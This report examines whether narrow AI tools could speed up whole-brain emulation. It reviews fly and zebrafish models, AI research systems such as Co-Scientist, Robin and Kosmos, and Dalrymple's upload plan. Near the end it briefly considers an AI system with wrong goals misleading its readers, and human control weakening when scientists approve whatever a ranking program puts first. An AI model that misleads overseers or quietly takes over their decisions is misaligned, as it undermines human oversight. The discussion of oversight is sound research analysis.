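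This is the best evidence that narrow tools can infer function from structure. A standard training method found hundreds of unmeasured properties, and many of its predictions were right. But it could do so only because neuroscientists already knew that this circuit detects motion, and because motion detection is easy to turn into a training signal. Shiu and colleagues say that such methods generally need a clearly defined task. Nobody can write down the task of the part of a person's brain that holds her childhood memories. A network trained to do something useful there might also do it differently from her brain.

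### Forecasting a fish brain from its own past

One could instead skip the mechanism and learn to predict brain activity from earlier activity, as weather models predict tomorrow's weather from past weather. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) built a public test of this idea, *ZAPBench*. They recorded 71,721 neurons in a young zebrafish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and darkness. A model is given either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity, predicts the next 30 seconds for every neuron, and is scored on the average size of its errors.

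The group compared machine-learning models with two crude guesses, one that repeats each neuron's recent average and one that repeats its usual response to whatever the fish is being shown. Most models beat these guesses overall, but in some settings only narrowly. When the models were given only four seconds of activity, just 53 of 120 runs beat the second guess at the end of the 30-second forecast. A model that worked directly on the three-dimensional video did best with this short input. Models that could use information from other neurons did not clearly outperform models that treated each neuron separately, which is odd because neurons drive one another.

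It is hard to say how much better a model could do on this test, because nobody knows how much of the activity is random. Smells, sounds and touch were also not fully controlled, and the microscope took about one image of the brain per second, much too slow to show single spikes. The recording covers only one fish for two hours. The benchmark should become most useful for emulation when that fish's connectome is ready. Its brain was imaged with an electron microscope after the recording, and in 2025 specialists were proofreading the connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues call such pairs of structural and functional data from one individual exceptionally rare. When the connectome is ready, the group can check whether the wiring improves the forecasts, and by how much.

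### A fly brain in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, Andregg's company, released a video of a simulated fly that it said ran on an emulated brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, linked to a virtual body in a physics simulator. The claim that a fly had been "uploaded" drew millions of views. A few days later, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company called the fly a work in progress and credited the existing connectome and brain models it was built on. One of the people behind the Berkeley model has since joined Eon.

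The weakest part is the link between brain and body. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Andregg says Eon could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned that fly's body, so it instead connected the brain activity that occurs when the fly "wants to move in certain ways" to an existing body model. The simulated fly flaps its wings but does not fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* (2026) asks for evidence that the model shows known signs of working memory, such as the patch of activity that tracks the direction of a fly's head, and asks how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, wants the field to agree on definitions and tests of success before anyone makes such claims.

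A newer map of the fly's entire nervous system suggests that the nerve cord matters a great deal. It shows local circuits that together coordinate the fly's behaviour, which challenges the idea that the brain controls everything centrally (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, 2026). If so, a model that joins a brain to a body with a handmade link could produce lifelike movement through different mechanisms from the fly's. By the distinction in Zanichelli and colleagues' report, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

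### Synapses that change over hours and days

All these models cover short periods. Each run of the Berkeley model simulates one second, and the zebrafish forecasts extend to 30 seconds. In the models of Shiu and Lappalainen, connection strengths stay fixed while the model runs, so the simulated fly cannot learn.

Real synapses strengthen or weaken with use. In many neurons the change depends on the order and timing of spikes, to within fractions of a second, and modellers can write simple rules for that. Other changes are much slower. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the example of taste aversion in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). An animal that becomes nauseous a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food, but not if the nausea comes within minutes or after several days. Researchers traced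 this to two chemical changes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. Someone who recorded those neurons for a few minutes at a time would find that they behaved differently on different occasions for no visible reason.

A connectome is a snapshot taken at death. It shows the number and size of the synapses, but not the rule by which they were changing. To learn the rule, researchers have to follow living synapses over time, which is slow and expensive. Byrnes also points out that many receptors start chains of chemical reactions inside the cell, which may alter how its synapses learn or which genes are active. Unlike the fast receptors that let ions through, these can act over almost any period. Zanichelli and colleagues say that most current models still leave out such chemical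 modulation.

The omission matters for the strategic case because an emulation with fixed synapses might behave like its original for half a minute but would form no lasting memories. Salamon's emulated safety researchers would have thousands of years to think, but they would be useless if they could not remember the previous day's work.

### More data or more understanding

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to build an emulation once a human connectome exists. The first is to measure how every type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, connect billions of these components according to the connectome, and run the result without knowing what any part is for. The second is to work out what the brain's circuits compute, write a program that computes the same things, and fill it with one person's learned connections. He doubts that the first way can work, and his strongest example is a reflex that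 releases milk during suckling.

When a rat suckles her young, certain neurons release oxytocin together every few minutes. Researchers took about twenty years to build a model in which these pulses emerged from the properties of single cells, even though the neurons are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what they wanted to explain. The cells turned out to release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. A thousand puzzles of that difficulty would take one group 20,000 years, or 500 groups 40 years. Byrnes thinks the brain has at most a few thousand distinct functional parts, because only about 20,000 genes have to specify them along with the rest of the body. He suspects that odd low-level components are about as numerous, so working from the bottom up saves no work.

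He adds that if a simulation built from the bottom up behaves wrongly, the team can't tell from it whether the missing piece is a receptor, a gene or a type of cell. He cites a circuit of about thirty neurons in the crustacean gut. Researchers have known its wiring for decades but still can't fully explain its behaviour.

In the discussion below his essay, a member of a workshop group called "Lo-Fi Uploading" replied that a project could avoid most of this biology by following much the same plan as the 2023 workshop's mouse upload, which would fit a network to recordings of the animal. The commenter added a second network, which would learn to predict the first one's parameters from a brain scan. This approach models function from structure with almost no understanding of how the brain works, and narrow predictors could do it in principle. But the second network would have to learn from many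 animals that had each been both recorded and scanned, and very few such datasets exist so far. The ZAPBench results also suggest that two hours of one animal's activity is far too little. Another commenter doubted that anyone could tell whether such a copy was accurate, since it might differ from the original in untested situations.

Another reply, closer to the objection to the whole plan, was that the failure with the worm meant emulation must wait for a "superhuman neurology AI". Byrnes thought this inference was too quick. He said that David Dalrymple, who had worked on emulating the worm, still hoped for a rapid human project, though Byrnes added that his own knowledge of the worm research was limited.

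Researchers found a piece missing from the Berkeley model when they investigated a cell type called Usnea. Real flies need Usnea to feed, but the model showed it as unimportant. Shiu and colleagues guessed that it might work through neuropeptides, slow chemical messengers that the model omits. When they blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides, in Usnea cells only, the flies fed as poorly as when the cells were silenced. A predictor trained on wiring would not have produced this hypothesis, because the wiring does not contain the relevant information. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) supplied another missing piece by reasoning from the fly's wiring that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes.

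Narrow tools can therefore estimate numbers when people know which numbers matter and have data to train on. Neither is true for slow changes in synapses, and more training will not help until someone has chosen what to measure and measured it. People have done this work so far, and there is no evidence that only a general AI could do it. Neuroscientists could make the guesses themselves over a century, but to finish in twenty years they would need something that produces and tests good guesses much faster. A system that also designed the tests and interpreted the results would be doing two of the four jobs that make up research autonomy.

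### What a partial emulation could give AI developers

Even if narrow tools and human guesswork succeed, the results could hasten AGI, the danger that Salamon and some participants in the 2023 workshop raised. Critics of emulation research argue that a project will reach a complete emulation only in stages, first emulating single neurons accurately, then pieces of cortex, then the rules by which they learn. AI developers could use these pieces without a whole emulated person. On this argument, a project that stalls halfway, as most do, has done harm without delivering the safe human-like mind it was meant to produce.

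The critics think machine learning makes this worse. Whenever a team fills a gap by training for good performance, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with motion, it adds something that works but may not be human, so the result could be more capable and less like the person. The dilemma is clearest with slow synaptic change. An emulation that lacks it cannot learn and so is not much use, but a project that can include it has found out how the brain learns, which is what developers of brain-like AI would most like to know.

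Byrnes accepts a good part of this. He would prefer an emulation that nobody understood, a file that could run a single kind, clever person and would break if anyone changed it, but he doesn't think anyone can make one. An emulation that people understood would let them try a cortex ten times larger, or replace human drives with a drive to raise a share price. If the methods became public, he expects that uploads would exist for at most a couple of years before other people built brain-like AGI. One commenter suggested having an AI reverse-engineer the brain, scramble the upload so that nobody could modify it, and then delete the AI. That would require trusting a system more capable than any neuroscientist, which the plan was supposed to avoid.

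Some supporters reply that mapping is different from emulating. A wiring diagram does not explain how the cortex learns, and researchers can already study small pieces of cortex in detail, so AI developers would learn little from a whole-brain map that they could not learn elsewhere. The map might also help safety by showing the many small cell groups outside the cortex that produce drives such as compassion. This reply is plausible for a project that stops at the connectome, and mapping may be fairly safe by itself. But the many predictions made from the fly's wiring show that maps do speed up the discovery of what circuits do. The fly models also got their results by adding functional information that a wiring diagram lacks, and emulation needs that information too.

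## AI systems that plan experiments: how much autonomy the work takes

When the Berkeley fly model failed to predict that the Usnea cells were important, Shiu and colleagues chose the question, designed the experiment, carried it out and interpreted the result themselves. An emulation project would run into a great many such mismatches, so its speed would depend partly on how much of this work AI could take over.

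An AI can do part of a job, such as proposing twenty experiments and leaving a person to pick one, or analysing data with a method that a person prescribed. Large claims have been made about how Google's Co-Scientist, FutureHouse's Robin and a later system, Kosmos, automate research, and each leaves different parts to people.

### Co-Scientist: ranked ideas for people to test

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of programs that call the same language model, Google's Gemini, with different instructions. A scientist types in a research goal and any constraints. One program searches the literature and drafts hypotheses. Another reviews each draft for errors and checks whether somebody has already proposed it. A ranking program then compares the drafts in pairs, with the model arguing for each side, and the winners gain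 points under the Elo system used for chess players. Another program combines or rewrites the best drafts and sends them back to be ranked again. Finally, the scientist receives a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments.

The Elo scores rise the longer the system runs, but Gemini itself assigns them, so they are weak evidence that the ideas are getting better. Biomedical experts also ranked Co-Scientist's answers to 11 research goals against those of three ordinary language models. Its average rank was 2.36, the best of the four, but random ranking would give 2.5.

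The laboratory tests are more informative. In one, Co-Scientist searched for approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists picked five of its 30 top candidates, and three of the five slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. One of the three, binimetinib, had done little for patients with advanced leukaemia in an earlier trial. Three out of five is also hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs the oncologists chose unaided would have worked.

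The group then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts again chose three to try, and one, KIRA6, had an effect. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, a very low concentration, and that of a non-cancerous line at 180. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, far more than the non-cancerous cells did. In two of the seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist proposed, the drugs worked better together than separately in both leukaemia lines tested.

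The best evidence that Co-Scientist can produce a good explanation comes from a microbiology test. Researchers had found out, but not yet published, how certain pieces of mobile DNA spread among many species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist the puzzle and a little background. Within two days it had ranked the right hypothesis first, which was that the DNA gets into new species by using the tails of different viruses. However, the researchers already knew that the question was a good one and had an answer. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), the leukaemia evidence supports the claim that the system produced candidates that passed laboratory tests in settings guided by experts.

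### Robin: a loop that includes the analysis

Robin goes further than Co-Scientist because it also analyses experimental results and uses them to plan the next experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025, *Robin*) tested it on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, giving it only the name of the disease. Robin's literature-search program read 151 papers, and Robin listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the ten in pairs and ranked a test of how well cells behind the retina clear away debris highest. Robin then searched about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might help the cells do this, and ranked them the same way.

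People tested the top five. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells as the debris, but the team used glowing beads because they were available. A program called Finch analysed the measurements, and the drug Y-27632 stood out. Robin suggested looking at which genes the drug switches on, which the team did. Robin also proposed more drugs. People tested ten in the second round, and the best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan.

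In Finch's analysis, ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a person who analysed the same experiment got 1.75-fold. An article about the finished study, *put the lab in the loop*, gives 1.89-fold from Robin and 1.75-fold from people, so the drug still had an effect, but a much smaller one than Finch reported. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) adds that the published study includes tests on primary human cells, which come directly from tissue. Nobody has shown that the drug helps patients with this disease.

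The main idea was not entirely new either. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improves this kind of clearing in weak cells from human donors. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, welcomed comments that the discovery was "obvious in retrospect". Most of what emulation needs from an experiment planner may be ideas like this one, since a connection between two papers can be useful even if an expert could have made it.

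According to the Robin preprint, the system automated "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". In the abstract of the *Nature* version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), the claim is limited to hypothesis generation and data analysis. *Nature* published the Robin and Co-Scientist papers on the same day in May 2026, and both teams stressed that a scientist would always be in the loop, according to Nature Asia.

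Ghareeb and colleagues first built Robin as an agent that could choose which of its tools to use next. It almost always used them in the same order, so they replaced it with a fixed script. Finch still decides how to analyse each dataset, but it can only edit and run code or submit an answer. This bears on the objection to the emulation plan, because planning a series of drug tests needed a lot of general knowledge but very little autonomy.

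### Kosmos and its result on neuronal wiring

Samuel Rodriques and White, who led the work on Robin, also supervised Kosmos at the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks to analyse the data or search the literature, and adds the results to a shared store of findings, which it uses to choose the next tasks. A typical run reads 1,500 papers, writes 42,000 lines of code and ends with three or four reports, in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code. Kosmos does no laboratory work and doesn't propose drugs to test.

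In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check the accuracy of 102 statements from three reports. The scientists confirmed 79.4 per cent overall. They confirmed 85.5 per cent of statements about data, 82.1 per cent of statements from the literature and 57.9 per cent of interpretations that combined the two. These percentages match 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19, so the figure for interpretations, the most important one for research autonomy, comes from only 19 statements.

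Mitchener and colleagues estimate that one Kosmos run does 4.1 months of an expert's work, assuming 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each analysis. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated about six months. Neither estimate subtracts the time people spend checking the output. A run makes 75 to 100 claims, and at the measured accuracy 15 to 20 of them would be wrong. If each claim took two hours to check, checking them all would reduce the time saved by about a month.

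One of the seven results the team presents concerns connectomes, which are wiring maps of nervous systems. Kosmos received tables listing each neuron's length, number of partners and number of synapses, drawn from eight connectomes in five species. Piazza and colleagues had found in an earlier preprint that such measurements follow lognormal curves, in which most neurons have few connections and a few have very many. They had also found power laws, so that doubling a neuron's length multiplies its number of synapses by a fixed factor. They proposed that these patterns arise because neurons grow by random percentages rather than random amounts.

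Kosmos reached much the same conclusions as the preprint. The lognormal fitted best of the three types of curve it tried. Kosmos found the power law in seven of the eight datasets, compared with all eight in the preprint, and it too suggested that growth by multiplication was the cause. The preprint was already online, so the language models might have learned the answer in training. But Kosmos found the lognormal curves and the power laws again when the team used older models, trained before the preprint appeared.

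Kosmos's numbers are less reliable. Mitchener and colleagues compared the centre of each fitted curve with the value in the preprint and called the agreement high, with correlations of 0.77 for synapses and 0.46 for partners. They left two datasets out of each comparison, including the FlyWire map of the fruit fly both times, because Kosmos's centre was impossibly far below any real neuron's count. That left at most six datasets, and neither correlation exceeds the roughly 0.81 needed for statistical significance with six points. Kosmos also concluded from a statistical test that the species do not share one distribution, which the team considers a mistake because the rescaled curves clearly overlap.

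The broad result therefore holds up, but the fitted values don't, and people had to catch the impossible ones. Even correct values would describe a whole population of neurons, but an emulation needs settings for particular neurons. Kosmos also started with clean tables, after the hard part of connectomics was done. It can handle about five gigabytes of data and is weak on raw images, and the images of one mouse brain would take up about 200 million times that much space.

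| Job | Co-Scientist | Robin | Kosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People set the goal | People name a disease, Robin proposes a mechanism to target | People set the objective, Kosmos picks lines of analysis |
| Designing the experiment | Suggests experiments, experts choose | Suggests tests and drugs, people choose and adapt | Designs analyses of existing data |
| Carrying it out | People | People | Runs its own code on data that people collected |
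| Interpreting the result | People | Analyses the data with instructions from experts, people check | Writes reports, people check |

None of these studies had people perform a neuroscience experiment that an AI had planned. The closest case in the Co-Scientist paper is a worked example on the causes of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. Gottweis and colleagues present the example only as an illustration.

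### When agents run the whole study

Computing research is the easiest field in which to give an agent a whole project, since it needs no laboratory, and AI developers already use agents in their own research. Earlier tests mostly involved submitting AI-written papers to conferences. Reviewers at a 2025 workshop scored one of three papers from one AI system high enough for acceptance. But reviewers' judgments are inconsistent. When a large AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

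Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used stricter judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that a table of data differs from what a model learned in training. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and graphics processors for its experiments.

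The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the agent, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

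The agents' first ideas were similar to the original authors', but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets they had made or picked by hand. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget unspent. The agents consulted AI reviewers many times, and these found many of the same faults as the human experts did, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of looking for a better approach. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

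The experiment covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Still, these agents had a great deal of autonomy and could use computers very well, yet they lacked the judgement to tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good idea. The objection to the emulation plan tends to treat these abilities as one. Poor judgement would probably do more harm in neuroscience, because an agent can rerun a program within the hour but cannot recover a discarded brain sample.

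### A simulated fish that disagrees with a real one

Suppose a team records the activity of a young zebrafish's brain, scans the same brain with an electron microscope, and builds a simulation from the wiring. When the simulated fish sees a flash, one group of neurons stops firing after two seconds. In the recording, the same neurons glow for twenty seconds.

The fault could lie in any of four places. The protein that makes neurons glow may fade slowly, so the cells only seem to be active. The tracing software may have wrongly split an axon that feeds activity back into the group. The simulation may have the wrong parameters, such as synapses that are too weak. Or the theory may be wrong because its equations leave out a slow chemical signal that keeps the neurons firing.

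| What the AI would have to do | Could a narrow tool do it? |
|---|---|
| Check whether the gap is larger than the variation between repeated flashes, and larger than a slow fade could explain | Yes, with enough repeats and measurements of the protein |
| Search for parameters that close the gap without spoiling other predictions | Yes |
| Find the traced connections that affect the group most, and re-examine their images | Yes, by combining the simulation with tracing software |
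| Choose, from the cells the team can stimulate, those that would best tell the remaining explanations apart | Yes, if each explanation exists as a working model |
| Stimulate those cells in a living fish | No, this takes people or laboratory robots |
| Suggest a mechanism that is in none of the models | Partly: a language model can list mechanisms known from other animals |
| Recognise that the project needs a kind of data nobody has collected, and judge whether it is worth the cost | Not on present evidence |

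Scanning kills the fish, so the team must stimulate the cells in another fish, whose wiring will not be identical. A good planner would have foreseen this and stimulated the first fish before scanning it. That is hard for a tool that starts work only when a mismatch appears.

A fixed procedure could run the first four steps without an agent, starting with the check that takes the fewest resources and ending with the one that takes the most. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a similar division of work for AI systems in general. Language models would generate many ideas, and separate modules would test each one for novelty and consistency, work out what it predicts and find an experiment that could decide between it and its rivals.

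The weakness of such a procedure is clearest in the standard rule for weighing explanations. After a result *d*, the probability of explanation *h* becomes

*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / Σ *P*(*d* | *h*′) *P*(*h*′)

where the sum in the denominator covers every explanation on the list. Say the program has only two, a tracing error and a wrong parameter, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The team stimulates some cells and gets a result that had a 2 per cent chance under the tracing error and a 0.1 per cent chance under the wrong parameter. The program is now 95 per cent sure of the tracing error (0.02 divided by 0.021), although neither explanation predicted the result at all well. If the real cause is a slow chemical signal, it isn't on the list, so no amount of data can raise its probability.

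A narrow tool can guard against this by raising an alarm whenever every explanation fits badly. The alarm would correctly indicate that something is missing, but not what it is.

### Fixed experiments and missing measurements

The case that weak AI is enough is strong as long as the experimental setup stays the same. Once people have decided what they can stimulate and record, a formula can plan experiments by searching a list of options for the one that should yield the most information. Robot laboratories already pick their trials this way. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines that kind of formula with a language model, which helps to find models of how a system works from few experiments. Robin's fixed script also supports the case for weak AI, as does Co-Scientist's leukaemia search, which drew on a prepared list of 2,300 approved drugs.

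A planner that can choose only among the measurements its setup allows will miss a useful one outside it. In Byrnes's example of the milk reflex, a planner choosing among recordings of spikes would not have found the chemicals that the cells release from their dendrites. Sandberg has a related worry that an emulation project will leave out a measurement that turns out to matter.

Kosmos has already made a small mistake of this kind. It analyzed data from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled, and concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making more from scratch. But the data gave only the amount of each chemical at one moment. Researchers have to follow a chemical over time to know how fast cells make it, so Mitchener and colleagues say this part of the conclusion can't be considered definitive. A system with better judgement would have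 asked for measurements over time.

Some evidence points the other way. Robin changed the kind of measurement it made, from how cells clear debris to which genes they use. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes a system called SAGA that can revise its own goal when early results suggest it is unproductive. Language models are trained on text about far more techniques than any one neuroscientist has read about, so they may be good at pointing out that another field has solved a similar problem. However, Robin switched to a routine test that many biologists would have run next. The harder cases are those where no existing technique can make the measurement, or where nobody has reason to suspect that it matters.

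People could keep those decisions for themselves, but whether that works depends on the baseline. If an emulation project produced a thousand mismatches that narrow tools couldn't resolve, a group of neuroscientists working over 20 years would face about one a week, which they could discuss properly. If AI saved 20 years on Schons's earliest date, only two years would remain, and they would face more than one a day, each needing its own experiments. The people running the project would then be tempted to let the AI decide.

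Even then, the AI would not have to be an agent. Co-Scientist has broad scientific knowledge but only returns text, so if it had the wrong goals, it would have few ways to do damage except by misleading its readers. Misuse is a more immediate problem for a system that finds cell-killing drugs, and Gottweis and colleagues include safety among its default criteria to stop it from enabling harmful research. Human control also weakens if the scientists stop reading closely. If they approve the top item on every list, the ranking program is in effect choosing the experiments, even though the scientists formally make each choice.

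## A plan for human uploads before 2040, and which steps AI could take over

In a 2023 talk at the Foresight workshop near Oxford, *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines*, David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) listed the steps of a whole human emulation project and ranked them by how soon AI could speed them up. He thought that with unlimited funding, this plan might produce human uploads, meaning emulations of particular people, before 2040. Dalrymple had earlier led an international effort to probe the worm's nervous system, with personal grants from Google co-founder Larry Page and investor Peter Thiel.

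That November jacobjacob, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, hosted a written dialogue about the plan, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). Dalrymple answered questions from the host, Sandberg and Thiergart. By then Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

### From dead tissue to a running model

Under the plan, technicians slice a preserved brain and soak the slices in a gel that swells them to 11 times their size in every direction. They photograph the slices with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin plane of tissue at a time. Fluorescent tags show how much of each important protein sits in each part of a neuron's membrane. A machine-learning model then turns the resulting map of wiring and proteins into equations for how the neurons behave. To train and check the model, the team grows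 small clumps of human neurons called organoids, records their activity while they are alive, and then scans them.

Dalrymple focuses on membranes because of how fast neurons must signal. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond faster still. In that time, molecules can cross the tiny gap at a synapse but cannot drift much further. Any other fast signal must be electrical, and voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. He concludes that thinking takes place in membranes and synapses, and that an emulation project can ignore most of what is inside the cell.

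But Dalrymple does not think the shape of the membranes is enough. Proteins embedded in them turn chemical signals into electrical ones and shape each pulse, and he expects at least dozens of these proteins to differ in ways that matter. Seung's hypothesis is that the human brain has only a few hundred types of cell, which a scan could identify by their shape. Dalrymple doubts this because he thinks memories depend largely on how many receptors each synapse has. He put the chance that membrane proteins would be an obstacle at about 70 per cent, and the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be one at about 30 per cent.

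Commenters objected that the argument covers only fast thinking. Someone who works on a problem for an hour may rely on changes in synapses, and one commenter noted that the worm stores some of what it learns in chemical circuits inside its neurons. Dalrymple agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of probably could not learn or form memories. They might still do useful research if hard problems can be split into pieces that need no lasting memory, but he was unsure whether they can. He did not think uploads would "save the world" even with working memory, which was part of the reason he had stopped pursuing them.

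Thiergart questioned how much researchers could learn from organoids. Some processes may involve the whole brain, and tissue cut off from them would lack its normal inputs. A team can test whether an emulated worm remembers where it found food, but an organoid has no behaviour, so the team can only compare patterns of activity. Almost any network of neurons with feedback produces rhythms, so a model could reproduce a rhythm that has no function and miss one that matters.

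The host asked whether a project could skip the scan and train a very large network to predict neural activity, much as a language model predicts the next word. Thiergart suspected that a model about the size of GPT-4 or its successor could do this if enough recordings existed. But she feared that the result would be powerful without having human values, because it might reach the same outputs by different means and behave unpredictably in new situations. Dalrymple largely agreed. This shortcut relies on AI more than anything else they discussed, and it gives up the main reason for wanting an emulation, that we would know roughly what it wants.

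### The cost of scanning

The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling it 11-fold in each dimension multiplies that by 1,331, to about 1.9 cubic metres. Dalrymple estimates that a light-sheet microscope covers 10,000 cubic microns a second, so one microscope would take six million years. Finishing in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each.

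He left out research and running costs and appears to have counted only one pass through the tissue. One of his two ideas for tagging many proteins is to wash out each set of tags, add another, and photograph the tissue again each time. E11 Bio did this seven times in its barcoding pilot. Seven passes would raise the cost to $840 billion unless the microscopes got faster.

Mass production would lower the cost. One participant assumed that the price falls by a fifth each time the number built doubles, so the last microscopes would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first. But manufacturers have already built some light-sheet microscopes, so part of that fall in price has already happened. If the thousandth microscope costs $200,000, the same curve gives a total of about $22 billion for one pass.

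Electron microscopes would now cost less than Dalrymple's original figure. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, estimate that one machine of the fastest type they considered would need 333,000 years to scan a human brain. Each machine costs about $500,000, so finishing in ten years would take about 33,000 machines and $17 billion. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome hoped for much less. According to Foresight Institute, he told the 2023 workshop that scanning every synapse in a human brain could take a year and cost under $100 million. With $100 million worth of these electron microscopes, the scan would take 1,667 years. They also show very little about which proteins are present, so they do not meet Dalrymple's main requirement.

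The cheapest option in the dialogue uses a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. X-rays pass deep into tissue, so researchers can image thick blocks. Dalrymple started from 600 seconds per cubic millimetre of expanded tissue and assumed that research would make this ten times faster. He arrived at about 3,000 years of work for one beamline, a station where researchers use the X-rays, and so at 300 beamlines for a ten-year scan. At $10 million each they would cost $3 billion. (His inputs actually give about 3,600 years and $3.6 billion.)

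| Method | Instruments for a ten-year scan | Cost of instruments | Membrane proteins visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet microscopes, expanded tissue | 600,000 | $120 billion | Dozens, if the tagging works |
| Electron microscopes, unexpanded tissue | 33,000 | $17 billion | Almost none |
| X-ray beamlines, expanded tissue | 300 | $3 billion | A few at most |

Fluorescent tags come in many colours, but a synchrotron beam has a single wavelength. The scan measures only how much of the beam passes through the tissue, so researchers could tell very few tags apart. The X-ray scan would therefore be enough only if receptor numbers can be predicted from synapse size and cell type. To find out, a project would tag proteins in samples from every brain region and train a model to predict them from shape. If the predictions were accurate, a narrow tool would cut the cost of the scan 40-fold. In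 no other part of the plan could an AI with so little autonomy contribute so much, but this works only if synapse shape does predict the proteins, however capable the AI is.

### Progress since the dialogue

Dalrymple said that with $1 billion he would set up several focused research organisations, which are non-profit start-ups that each work on one technical problem. Protein tagging came first on his list, which also included a dedicated beamline, organoids with many types of human neuron, robotic assembly lines for microscopes, and finishing the worm emulation.

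E11 Bio is one such organisation. Its method detects more than 20 separate signals in expanded tissue, which Payne says can include ion channels and cell-type markers as well as barcodes. Its pilot also showed that tissue can survive repeated washing, which Dalrymple had listed as an open problem. But the barcodes are artificial proteins, and Dalrymple needs to measure the natural amounts of dozens of receptors. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still named the lack of molecular detail as a weakness of most wiring maps.

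The X-ray route is less developed. In *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, Collins (2026) reports what he believes are the first X-ray images of any cell structure in expanded tissue, made with a $20,000 grant. They show the bodies of mouse neurons but none of their branches, because the gold stain stuck to too much of the tissue. The stain also reached only the edges of the sample. Collins used a laboratory X-ray machine, and he expects a synchrotron beam to destroy the gel unless the tissue is frozen. Nobody has shown that freezing works with this method.

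Collins was previously much more optimistic than Dalrymple. His essay *Feasibility of mapping the human brain with expansion x-ray microscopy*, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, suggested that the whole scan might take about a year and cost roughly $10 million. His 2026 paper puts the speed of current synchrotron systems at up to half a cubic millimetre a minute, half the speed Dalrymple assumed improved systems would reach. At that speed, a ten-year scan would need about 700 beamlines, costing $7 billion.

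Other X-ray methods work without expansion. Paul Scherrer Institute's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach* reports that the Swiss synchrotron now produces up to 100 times more of the X-rays needed for one high-resolution but slow method. Its scientists say this could in principle make imaging 100 times faster, but they still have to learn how to use the extra X-rays efficiently. Francis Crick Institute's *Can X-rays reveal how the brain is wired?* (2026) describes the work of Andreas Schaefer's group in London towards a map of the mouse brain.

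A ten-year scan that finishes before 2040 would have to begin by the end of 2029. All the microscopes or beamlines would have to be running by then, with a tagging method that works on human brains. Even if a synchrotron or a cheaper microscope makes the scan affordable, the tagging chemistry is unlikely to be ready in three years.

### Dalrymple's order, from easiest to hardest

Dalrymple ranked five kinds of work by how soon AI could speed them up. The table keeps his order and adds, for each kind, the weakest type of AI that seems able to do most of the work.

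| Work, easiest first | AI needed | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the images | Narrow tool | Correct the remaining errors |
| Modelling the neurons' dynamics | Narrow tool to fit parameters, general assistant to suggest mechanisms | Decide what to measure, and measure it |
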